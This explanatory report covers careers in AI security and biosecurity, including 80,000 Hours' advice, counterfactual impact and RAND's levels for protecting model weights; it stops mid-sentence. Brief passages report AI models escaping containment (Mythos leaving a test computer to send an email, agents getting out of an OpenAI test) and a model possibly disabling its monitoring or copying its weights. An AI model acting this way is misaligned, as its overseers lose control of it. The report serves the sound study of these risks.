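# Career paths and talent needs for reducing catastrophic risk from AI and biosecurity

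## What kinds of work reduce these risks, and how is the value of a career judged?

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or disables people on a global scale. Many researchers who study such risks think the largest ones come from advanced artificial intelligence and engineered disease. A small group of organisations advises, trains and funds people who choose their jobs to make either kind of catastrophe less likely.

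### How AI and biology could cause a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe could start with theft or misuse. Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and remove its safeguards. *AI security*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, gives the examples of a rogue state stealing weights to carry out cyberattacks and terrorists tricking a model into helping them design a virus. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its model Mythos because, the company said, the model had found exploitable flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

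An AI system could also act against its operators' intent without any outsider's involvement. Developers already use AI to write code and help build the next models, so a model with its own goals might disable the monitoring meant to catch it or copy its weights elsewhere. 80,000 Hours reports that Mythos escaped an isolated test computer during training, went online and sent an email. This was far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that containment can fail. Competition makes both dangers worse. Companies and states have a reason to skip precautions when they cannot check what their rivals are doing, and a treaty to slow down is hard to agree on if nobody can verify who is training what.

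The biological risks have a longer record. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* lists both accidents and deliberate releases. A leak from a British laboratory caused the last smallpox death in 1978, and in 1984 followers of the Rajneesh movement infected more than 750 people by putting Salmonella in Oregon salad bars. States have run weapons programmes too. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China with anthrax, cholera and plague during the Second World War, and in 1979 a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax, killing about 60 people. The worry for the future is mostly about engineered pathogens. Evolution does not select viruses for deadliness, but someone building a weapon could aim for it, and the tools for editing and synthesising genes keep getting cheaper.

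For biological risks, 80,000 Hours relies on a forecasting tournament in which forecasters and subject experts gave median estimates of roughly 1–3% for the chance that a biological event kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For human extinction, the medians ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. These figures are best read as informed opinion, because the organisers drew their experts from people who already worked on catastrophic risks, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast decades ahead.

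### The main kinds of work

Most of the jobs in the table come from 80,000 Hours' AI security review and its companion for biology, *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*.

| Kind of work | A job on AI risk | A job in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research who tests ways to contain a model that may be working against its operators | Computational biologist who looks for signs of a new outbreak in genetic material from sewage |
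| Engineering | Hardware engineer who designs chip packaging that reveals tampering | Mechanical engineer who designs a cheaper reusable respirator |
| Security | Security engineer who protects model weights at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time | Programmer who improves the checks that DNA sellers run on orders and customers |
| Policy | Analyst at the think tank RAND who works on security rules for AI companies | Official who buys respirators for a national stockpile |
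| Founding and operations | Founder of a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems | Operations manager who arranges contracts and permits for sewage sampling in many cities |
| Grantmaking | Grantmaker who chooses among proposals for AI security research | Grantmaker who decides which disease-detection projects get money |
| Training | Organiser of a course that teaches security professionals about AI risk | Mentor on a biosecurity fellowship |

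80,000 Hours thinks biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders and operations staff than AI safety, because several of its best ideas already work on a small scale and need someone to manufacture and distribute them. AI work leans more towards research, programming, writing and advocacy. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy argued in 2019 that a career in security could help reduce catastrophic risk, but the work requires professional experience that few people in AI safety have.

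A person can also contribute by "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* describes Jeff, a Google software engineer whose salary in 2012 was about $250,000. He gave away half, nearly enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. After about ten years of this, he joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project (now known as SecureBio) that looks for new pandemics in sewage and other samples. He started out writing code and analysing data, and later led the project. Jeff believes he does far more good there than he would by donating to it, because the project needs people more than money. This is his own estimate, and 80,000 Hours, which promotes such moves, chose the story, but it illustrates how the choice between giving and working can depend on whether a project needs money or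 people more.

### Who gives the advice

80,000 Hours publishes career guides, runs a job board and advises people one to one. These services are free because donations cover the cost. In March 2025 it announced a shift towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work), according to the encyclopaedia article *80,000 Hours*. Because it exists to move people into certain careers, it has a reason to see those careers as important and short of staff. It has also publicly corrected itself on the calculation discussed at the end of this section.

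Coefficient Giving, a funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion and claimed to have "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. 80,000 Hours calls it the largest funder of biosecurity work. A funder's interests only partly overlap with a job-seeker's, because the funder gains when many good candidates compete for jobs at the organisations it supports, whether or not the unsuccessful ones find other work.

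Two training organizations come up repeatedly. MATS runs a research fellowship, mostly in AI safety, with a biosecurity track. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses, including one on biosecurity. Both need applicants and are easier to justify if trained people are scarce.

80,000 Hours, MATS, BlueDot and Coefficient Giving are connected, so if all four said that a skill was in demand, that would be less than four separate pieces of evidence. 80,000 Hours sends readers to MATS, to BlueDot's course and to Coefficient Giving's form for people interested in biosecurity work. It also has its roots in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited time and money, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes that Tuna and Moskovitz's money supports.

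### Comparing problems

The advisers assess the problem before the job. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* scores a problem on its scale (how many people it affects, how badly and for how long), its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and its solvability. Coefficient Giving uses nearly the same criteria, which it calls importance, neglectedness and tractability. The scores roughly multiply, so an extra worker is ten times as valuable on a problem ten times as big, other things being equal.

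Neglectedness matters because additional work on a problem tends to have diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that progress grows with the logarithm of the resources spent. If progress is *k* × ln(*R*), where *R* is total resources and *k* is a constant, then one more unit of resources adds about *k*/*R*. In a field with ten times the resources, a newcomer has about a tenth of the effect. However, 80,000 Hours says returns can increase while fewer than about a hundred people work on an issue. Some specialities within AI security may well be that small. Neglectedness could be a misleading guide there, because a newcomer might achieve little until others join.

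The result also depends heavily on which spending is counted. One estimate in an 80,000 Hours profile puts world spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks at around $130 billion. Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the profile, once estimated about $1 billion a year for the most catastrophic biological risks, after weighting spending by how much it helps against them. The two figures give values of *k*/*R* that differ by a factor of 130. Lewis's figure seems more relevant to someone changing careers, but its weighting is a judgement.

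80,000 Hours ranks AI somewhat above pandemics on these criteria. It thinks AI is more likely to cause extinction or something comparably bad, and that work on AI risk is more neglected. It also acknowledges that AI risk is more speculative and that biosecurity has better-tested solutions. It says it cares most about effects on future generations. A reader who gives those effects less weight, or trusts historical precedent more, could reasonably rank pandemics higher.

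### Comparing jobs

When comparing roles that address the same problem, the advisers look at how much each role contributes and how well the person suits it. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit as the chance of succeeding in a job compared with average. *Personal fit*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as the person's productivity in the job divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it.

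That ratio already includes a comparison with other applicants. So does counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens when a person takes a job and what would have happened if they hadn't. The standard example is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have done most of them, so she has not saved 100 additional lives. The difference can even be negative. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the hypothetical example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives a patient but damages the patient's spine. The patient would have recovered fully if the paramedics had done it.

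In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, since someone else would otherwise do it. It withdrew this claim and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), partly because the simple version of the argument may have put people off useful jobs. That version is too simple because the employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the runner-up, and the runner-up is then free to do something useful elsewhere.

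This example, with invented numbers, shows how much these corrections matter. An engineer applies for a job at a biosecurity nonprofit and has a 20% chance of getting it. She would produce 100 units of useful work a year, and the next-best applicant would produce 80.

- If the nonprofit would otherwise hire the next-best applicant, her application is worth 0.2 × (100 − 80) = 4 units a year.
- If the post would otherwise stay empty, it is worth 0.2 × (100 − 0) = 20 units.

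Her ability is the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from whether the employer had anyone else to hire. That depends on whether there is a talent shortage, meaning a lasting state in which employers cannot fill posts with people able to do them at the pay and conditions on offer. She usually will not know whether the post would stay empty without her. If the probability that it would is *s*, the value is 0.2 × (20 + 80*s*), so a one-in-four chance doubles the value from 4 to 8. A shortage would probably also improve her odds of an offer. If they rose from 20% to 50%, the value with an otherwise empty post would be 50 units, more than twelve times the 4 units when the employer has someone else to hire and her odds are 20%.

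The sum so far leaves out what she gives up. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals*, a post on the EA Forum, subtracts the good that a recruit would have done elsewhere. Suppose her present job, through her donations, is worth 30 units. If the nonprofit had a runner-up who now finds no other useful work, her application is worth 0.2 × (20 − 30) = −2, and she would do better to stay where she is. If the runner-up instead produces 60 units in a second post that would have stayed empty, her application is worth 0.2 × (20 + 60 − 30) = 10. With no runner-up at all, it is worth 0.2 × (100 − 30) = 14. A shortage of people across the field can therefore make her move worthwhile even when her own post had another good applicant, but in a crowded field the runner-up may just keep applying.

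The same arithmetic applies to supporting roles. 80,000 Hours suggests that an assistant who saves a researcher 10% of their time has 10% as much impact as the researcher. A comment under *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* objects that this holds only if nobody else would have done the job as well. If another assistant would have saved 8%, the gain from hiring the first is two percentage points.

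Work can also do harm, which matters for jobs at companies that build advanced AI. 80,000 Hours asked AI experts whether people worried about the technology should take roles that advance it, and the experts disagreed. 80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful role is justified because another applicant would otherwise take it. It objects on moral grounds, and also because a large harm would still be large if this consideration cut it in half.

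80,000 Hours suggests that people considering a specific job ask the employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An employer in the middle of recruiting has some reason to say it would struggle. How long its last few vacancies stayed open, and whether it filled them, would be better evidence.

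## Why was information security proposed as a way to reduce catastrophic risk?

Information security means preventing people without permission from reading, altering or destroying information and the systems that hold it. Most people who do this work protect ordinary businesses. The idea that it could also help prevent global catastrophes owes much to *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, a 2019 post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The post argued that AI companies and biosecurity researchers would both need protection from very capable thieves, and that few security experts focused on global catastrophic risks (GCRs). It was not an official position of the funder, but most of its evidence came from Zabel and Muehlhauser's work there.

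### The argument about AI

The AI half of the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. As AI systems become more capable, states and other attackers will make more sophisticated and better-funded attempts to steal them.
2. Without highly skilled and experienced security teams, some of these attempts will succeed.
3. Theft makes it more likely that somebody malicious or careless is the first to use a very powerful system.
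4. Theft also intensifies races between developers, which leaves less time for testing and for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend).
5. A person can therefore do a lot of good on such a security team, if they are better at the job than whoever the company would otherwise hire or understand these particular dangers better.

A footnote explains how fear of theft could affect even a careful developer. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its rivals and wants to spend six months testing a new model. If it trusts its security, it can run the tests and still be six months ahead. If it expects a rival to steal the model in the meantime, it could lose its whole lead during the tests, so it has a reason to skip them.

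Zabel and Muehlhauser gave little evidence for these steps. They said the view was common among people who had studied AI strategy for several years, and they thanked staff at OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and several research institutes for feedback on the post. Attempts at theft seem very likely to increase, since a more valuable technology attracts more thieves. The claim that a stolen system would end up in careless hands is weaker, because it assumes that the company that built the system is more careful than whoever steals it. Someone who thinks the leading developers are reckless will see less benefit in protecting their systems.

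The proposal also included research roles for security experts, for example studying how AI will automate hacking or how rival developers could prove to each other that they are keeping an agreement.

### The argument about biology

In biology, Zabel and Muehlhauser worried mainly about documents that reveal where defences against pathogens are weak. In their example, a researcher reviews the development of countermeasures against different types of pathogen and writes down the gaps so that somebody can close them. The same notes would help an attacker choose a pathogen. Researchers call this an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Zabel and Muehlhauser said that worries about such hazards already made it harder for Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded to study important parts of the problem.

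They thought sophisticated thieves were most likely to be states. Public statements and conversations with national security specialists had persuaded them that some states were probably running secret bioweapons programmes, and they feared that cheaper and more powerful biotechnology would tempt states to expand them. States are also the most able to carry out advanced cyberattacks. A small nonprofit with a list of weaknesses in the world's defences might therefore have to protect it from an intelligence agency.

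This argument has a gap, because a state with a weapons programme already employs biologists who could find many of the same weaknesses themselves. Stolen notes would help a terrorist group more, but such a group is less able to steal them. Theft could still save a state time or show it something its own scientists had missed, so security would still have some benefit. But that benefit looks smaller than in the AI case, where the thief gets a finished system that may have been very expensive to build.

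A commenter under the post suggested a different use for security skills in biology. Hackers might take over a DNA synthesis machine or an automated laboratory to make a dangerous organism, or bypass the checks on orders for banned sequences. This threat doesn't depend on what the attacker already knows, because the attacker wants the equipment. The commenter expected companies to neglect the problem until an attack had produced something dangerous.

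### Open Philanthropy's failed search

The post's most concrete evidence is that Open Philanthropy began a preliminary search for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had failed to find one by the time the post appeared more than a year later. The expert would have worked out which protective measures were feasible and how far they would deter attackers, helped Open Philanthropy's grantees adopt them, and built up a field of people doing similar work.

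Senior security professionals and candidates described a "seller's market" in which talented people could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures and often involved managing large teams on interesting projects. Open Philanthropy offered less prestige within the profession, and its varied job matched no standard title, which would put off cautious candidates.

Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge applicants well. It was wary of letting a newcomer see sensitive information and learn where its grantees were vulnerable. It worried, too, that grantees would feel obliged to work with someone their funder had hired, even if they had misgivings.

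One failed search is weak evidence of a general shortage. An employer that cannot evaluate candidates and is unusually afraid of choosing the wrong one would struggle to hire in any market, and the salary offered was not reported. Still, in this case money and a good cause were not enough to find this kind of person quickly.

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that the field probably needed about 3 to 15 such people at the time, mostly in AI. They considered it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more frequent and sophisticated.

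These numbers are small for a career recommendation, and the post recommended the path only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. They would at least have a well-paid profession to fall back on. The post suggested training on a strong security team at a company such as Google, or perhaps at an agency such as America's NSA or Britain's GCHQ. One reader replied that the post had prompted them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google, starting the following Tuesday.

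### Early objections

One commenter doubted that hiring was especially hard, having hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no worse than other hiring. Someone who needs advice on encrypting cloud servers can probably get it, perhaps for $200 an hour or more. One author replied that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants and they had not met its needs. It wanted someone who could build a new threat model, covering who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes are open to them. The attackers might include a state that had singled out the organisation. That person would also need to design partly custom defences and train the staff who would have to use them.

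The comments under a later career review by Jarrah Bloomfield contain two examples of how people with ordinary security expertise can focus on the wrong goal. In one, an organisation with altruistic goals explained its mission to security contractors, who then wrote policies telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the other, the head of security at a large technology company heard about the damage that stolen AI could do to the world and recommended that AI companies buy cyber insurance, which would have protected only those companies. These are only anecdotes, but they make the authors' complaint easier to understand.

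Another commenter argued that if the problem is that experts lack context, a few people who have it could run a consultancy and help many organisations manage their contractors, so hardly anyone else would need to retrain. Someone replied that each organisation still needs one person with the authority to make security decisions and the responsibility when they go wrong, which a consultancy usually lacks. A consultancy seems reasonable for small nonprofits, but it is less useful to a large AI company that needs a whole security team.

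One author recalled that the number of jobs had been the main concern in conversations before the post came out, and accepted that security would probably have fewer high-impact jobs than AI policy. But the author argued that very few people focus on catastrophic risk, and fewer still would suit security work, so they might not meet the need even if many of them tried. This argument holds only if employers need people with that focus. If a good security engineer can learn the relevant facts about AI in a few months, employers can recruit from the entire profession.

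The objection that has held up best came from a commenter who had done a little security work and had once tried to hire a security officer. They suspected that choosing security as a career and becoming good at it is harder than doing the same in machine learning, so it might be better to interest established security experts in catastrophic risks. One obstacle, the commenter said, was that many security people they knew thought these concerns were wrong. Zabel and Muehlhauser had themselves warned that the training would be very challenging, mainly for technical reasons. When asked how much ability it required, one of them said the standard was closer to "don't do this if you struggled with school maths" than to a demand for exceptional talent.

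### Could better security make things worse?

The 2019 argument assumes that protecting a developer benefits everyone else. Bloomfield's review goes further and describes security as a relatively safe career morally, because preventing attacks generally helps even when the targeted organisation does no clear good. Much of the harm from a hack can fall on outsiders, such as people who trusted the company with their private information. This reasoning is convincing for a shop that holds customer records, but it is harder to apply to an AI company if its own product could cause the catastrophe.

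*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the EA Forum, describes one way security could backfire. If rivals can easily steal the winner's model weights, winning the race to build very powerful AI brings only a brief lead, and losing isn't so bad. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so states have more reason to race. The post presents this effect as plausible but does not claim that it is likely or that it outweighs the benefits.

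How this fits with the 2019 argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that being the only state with such a system is worth 100 points, and that a rival who steals it removes that advantage. If the chance of theft is 80%, the winner can expect an advantage of 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. If better security cuts the chance to 20%, the expected advantage is 80 points, so each side has four times as much reason to come first. But the winner's chance of keeping its lead while it runs safety tests also rises from 20% to 80%. Which effect is larger depends on how hard states would race anyway and on whether the winner would use the extra time to be careful.

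In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan considers two extremes of model security. If models are trivial to steal, only a philanthropist would pay to develop AI that matches human abilities, because nobody could profit from it. If they are impossible to steal, there is a huge incentive to invest, because the first to succeed could dominate everyone else. Jordan admits to being confused that this reasoning predicts much less willingness to invest than companies show. Jordan thinks states could almost certainly steal models from the leading developers, yet investment continues. This suggests that investors either don't expect theft or expect to profit despite it. In that case, somewhat better security might not speed up the race much.

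In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before the second Trump administration took office, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that security should come before other goals in AI policy. He argues that governments cannot regulate a technology that can easily be stolen and used elsewhere. Companies will not fix the problem unprompted, because a company with lax security may never discover a theft, and much of the damage would fall on others. A company that slows its research to improve security may also lose ground to competitors, so Brundage wants coordinated improvement that doesn't put the first company to act at a disadvantage. He adds that secure chips, data centres and security clearances take longer to arrange than a new generation of models takes to arrive, whereas AI could do more of the safety research later. He also expects better security to help America keep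 its lead in AI, though this will not reassure people who fear a race between America and China.

A different objection is that people who work on safety make a dangerous company look responsible. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier developer, says the answer is always no. It argues that most safety work at these companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems, and that the incentives there distort what employees think and do. Its examples come from alignment and model testing. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which was supposed to make models easier to control but also helped companies sell chatbots.

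A similar argument applies to security, perhaps more directly. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to stronger security once a model passed certain capability thresholds. If the company could not put adequate protection in place, it would pause the training of comparable or more capable models. Security staff who met the standard would therefore remove an obstacle to further training. But the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so without those staff, the company might have trained the same model with weaker protection.

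Security can also concentrate power. *Could a company overpower nations* raises the concern that a company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. Keeping several companies equally capable might prevent this, but according to the paper, a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety. Theft would break one company's monopoly, but crudely, since the system would go to whoever is best at espionage, and nobody could hold that thief to account either. 80,000 Hours accepts part of the concern in its 2026 review of AI security, which says that even a secure system that does what its owner wants could set off an arms race or help its owner seize power.

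80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten August 2024) treats security differently from most other jobs at these companies. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles, including those in sales, fundraising and recruitment, speed up progress towards dangerous systems, and it advises against them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leadership. But it guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. The earlier version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, was more favourable to the companies in general, saying that "many" roles had high potential to reduce risk, where the rewrite says "some".

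80,000 Hours discloses its connections to the AI industry. The rewrite cites an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risks. Karnofsky cofounded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, and his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

People on both sides agree that the job can change the person who takes it. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay makes some employees stay longer than they think they should, and that companies have encouraged applicants for safety roles to apply for other jobs. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The two sides disagree about how much a newcomer would learn. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* praises the talented colleagues and mentorship at frontier developers, while the author who always answers no describes chaotic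 teams with little direct mentoring.

The objection about racing is the most serious of these, because it would apply even to an honest company with excellent staff. So far it is only a theoretical argument, as is much of the 2019 case that theft would worsen races. The guess that security helps at any company, however irresponsible, seems too strong. Security reduces risk most when the likely thief is more dangerous than the developer, so someone who thinks a company is about as reckless as the people trying to steal from it has little reason to work there. They could still use security skills elsewhere. The essay that rules out frontier developers recommends RAND, the nonprofit Palisade and government AI institutes, all of which 80,000 Hours also suggests for security work.

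### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours before publishing it, and the organisation adopted it gradually. In June 2020, 80,000 Hours thought information security might be as promising for many people as its top recommendations, but said it hadn't investigated the field much.

Bloomfield's review followed in 2022. It opens with the 2016 theft of emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, after the campaign's IT team had called a phishing message legitimate. The review covers biology as well as AI. It describes how beginners can enter the field through a degree or a junior IT support job, and recommends spending a few years at an organisation with good security before moving somewhere more important. It also warns that many employers want security staff only to comply with regulations, and that people in those jobs often find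 they make little difference. One commenter suggested that effective altruism needed more "head of security" people, who could explain risks to a chief executive and hire others. Someone agreed in a reply, but pointed out that such people tend to be senior, while people in effective altruism tend to be early in their careers.

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours moved information security into its top group of career recommendations with *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. People it had spoken to at key organisations, particularly AI companies, often said that security roles were important and hard to fill. 80,000 Hours also cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Because that forecast covers the whole economy, it supports the claim that security skills are a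 good fallback, but not the claim that security work reduces catastrophic risk. The AI companies' comments are more relevant, though they came from employers who benefit when more people train for their vacancies.

80,000 Hours had rewritten the review as "AI security" by 2026. The new version omits biosecurity and adds the containment of AI systems that act against their operators. 80,000 Hours now says the work is a much better fit for people with security experience, because they can learn what they need about AI far more quickly than an AI specialist can learn security. It encourages them to apply for jobs straight away. For newcomers, its suggestions include joining a research fellowship or quickly becoming expert in one narrow subfield.

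This is close to what the commenter proposed in 2019. The hope in the original post was that people who already cared about catastrophic risks would learn security, whereas the main hope now is that security professionals will come to care about the risks. Part of the reason for the change is that 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to learn to think like attackers. The change isn't evidence that the old advice was wrong for people who started training in 2019, since they could have considerable experience by now.

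### Has the forecast come true?

Zabel and Muehlhauser's ten-year forecast runs to 2029, but there is already some evidence about it. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that its next security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to do security or "security-adjacent" work. The Information reported in December 2023 that the company had grown from 85 to 300 people within the year, and the same share of 300 would be 15 to 30 people. At that share, a single company would need 250 to 500 employees to have 25 people doing this work, and 750 to 1,500 to have 75. Since there are several frontier developers, total demand has very probably passed 25, and probably 75 too, if everyone who helps to protect these companies counts.

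That count is generous, because the forecast was about security experts in roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's job advertisements show how hard these are to pick out. Its *Senior Software Security Engineer* posting describes a team that safeguards AI systems and also maintains users' trust. Its *Security GRC Specialist* posting is for a compliance team that tracks what regulators and customers expect, as well as emerging norms on AI safety. In 2026 Anthropic advertised a job on a team that assesses risks across all of the company's security. An engineer in any of these posts might work both on making model weights harder to steal and on answering a customer's questionnaire.

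Staff numbers can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in early April. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Those engineers alone are about twice the figure of 75, but few of them were security experts in the sense that Zabel and Muehlhauser meant, and the company did not say how many worked on security.

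A stricter count would include only people whose job is to keep out states, since states were the 2019 post's main concern. The 5–10% figure is of limited use for this count because it belonged to a standard that covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and less targeted state hacking, but explicitly excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic. The company planned a higher standard against those programmes but gave no staffing estimate for it. Published figures are therefore not enough to tell whether demand for this narrower group has reached 25.

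Even with more demand, the jobs may not go to people who trained because of the post. The Stack reported that Anthropic had recruited its new head of security, Vitaly Gudanets, from Netflix, and was hiring for conventional specialities such as incident response and cloud security. Zabel and Muehlhauser had found it hard to attract such people to a funder and its grantees, but Anthropic, which is famous and well funded, seems to have less trouble.

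Small research organisations are closer to the grantees originally envisaged. In 2026, the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* listed a job at Epoch AI for an IT and security specialist, paying $125,000 to $155,000. The job combines managing staff access and IT systems with practical security, so it too only partly fits the forecast.

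## What do security staff at an AI developer do, and how much can they protect?

Security staff at an AI developer list what needs protecting, work out who might attack it, choose defences, test them and respond when something goes wrong. Large developers divide this work among specialists led by a chief information security officer (CISO). In a small organisation one person may do nearly all of it, often while also looking after the office computers.

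### What they protect

Security engineers, who build and maintain the defences, are usually responsible for the list. They need to know where the company keeps everything valuable, who can reach it, and what would happen if someone stole or altered it.

Security staff at an AI developer tend to prioritize protecting model weights. Much of the debate about how to do so uses the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND (2024) report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report focuses on weights because they hold the results of all the expensive parts of training. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

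Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They can take up terabytes, so stealing them means moving a lot of data, and most employees need to use the model but not to copy its weights. Research methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal one.

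Training data often comes from public websites, so keeping it secret matters less than preventing tampering. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who alters the data could teach a model to work secretly towards the attacker's goals. Engineers also have to protect credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let people and programs into other systems.

Security staff can easily leave internal tools off a list of a company's most sensitive systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) got out of a test at OpenAI in July 2026 through an internal service that supplied software packages, a service few people would have put on such a list.

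### Who might attack

The next step is a threat model. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. It also lists 38 ways to reach a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Four categories cover familiar digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, compromising the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, access to isolated data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people.

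RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter, or 31, according to its conclusion. By the first count, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security. The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack route would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes but more than 1 for states. A team that has dealt only with criminals may never have had to consider those eight, which helps explain why 80,000 Hours lists national security experience among the most useful backgrounds.

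The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and disagreed more about states. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Because of this secrecy, counting known attacks would understate the danger, and outsiders cannot check much of what these experts believe.

Insider-risk analysts study threats from people who already have access. Some of these people are thieves or employees under pressure from a foreign government, but RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who make honest mistakes. Analysts help decide how much access each job needs and investigate unusual activity. Experience in investigations or counter-intelligence is useful, as is the tact to do this work without making colleagues hide their errors.

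### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines a security level for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists a few of these measures and what RAND's benchmarks imply about staff.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login; records of who uses sensitive files | People who can handle a basic incident |
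| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews | Qualified people available at all times |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying weights difficult; two independent layers of security | A larger team with experience of advanced attackers such as states |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers | People who have dealt with intelligence agencies or can find unknown software flaws |
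| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers | Probably help from the national security community as well |

RAND assigned each defence to the level matching the weakest class of attacker that could feasibly use the route it blocks, then adjusted the results with the experts. These are informed judgements, and no trial has shown that a company with every SL4 measure would keep out the attackers that SL4 describes. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. Gifts funded the work, but one co-author, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. Irregular could gain business if developers took the recommendations seriously.

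Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company could not secure the weights without cutting that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

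Hardware specialists matter most at the higher security levels, because at SL4 RAND no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose machines with the most critical protections. They might work on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a processor is using it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The work calls for experience in chip design, cryptography or the security of physical devices.

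Hardware that limits how fast data can leave can slow the theft of a model's weights, but it can also restrict legitimate use. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. Copying everything takes about 27 minutes. If the hardware allows only 1 megabyte a second, copying takes 23 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. But if each user receives 100 one-byte characters a second, the same limit allows only 10,000 people to use the model at once. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether they would severely harm legitimate use.

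In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible". A company would have to keep model weights on a completely isolated network except where it needed them to serve customers. Some of the equipment for this did not exist, and parts of the work could take years. The CISO would also need the authority to delay a product or refuse a convenient tool, because even SL4 requires a company to prioritize preventing leaks over its other goals.

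### What protection costs a small team

RAND gives no prices, so every number in this example is invented. Twenty researchers have trained a valuable model. The main copy sits in a reasonably secure online store, but several people keep spare copies on their own machines. The team's security engineer estimates the chance of theft by ordinary criminals or insiders over a year:
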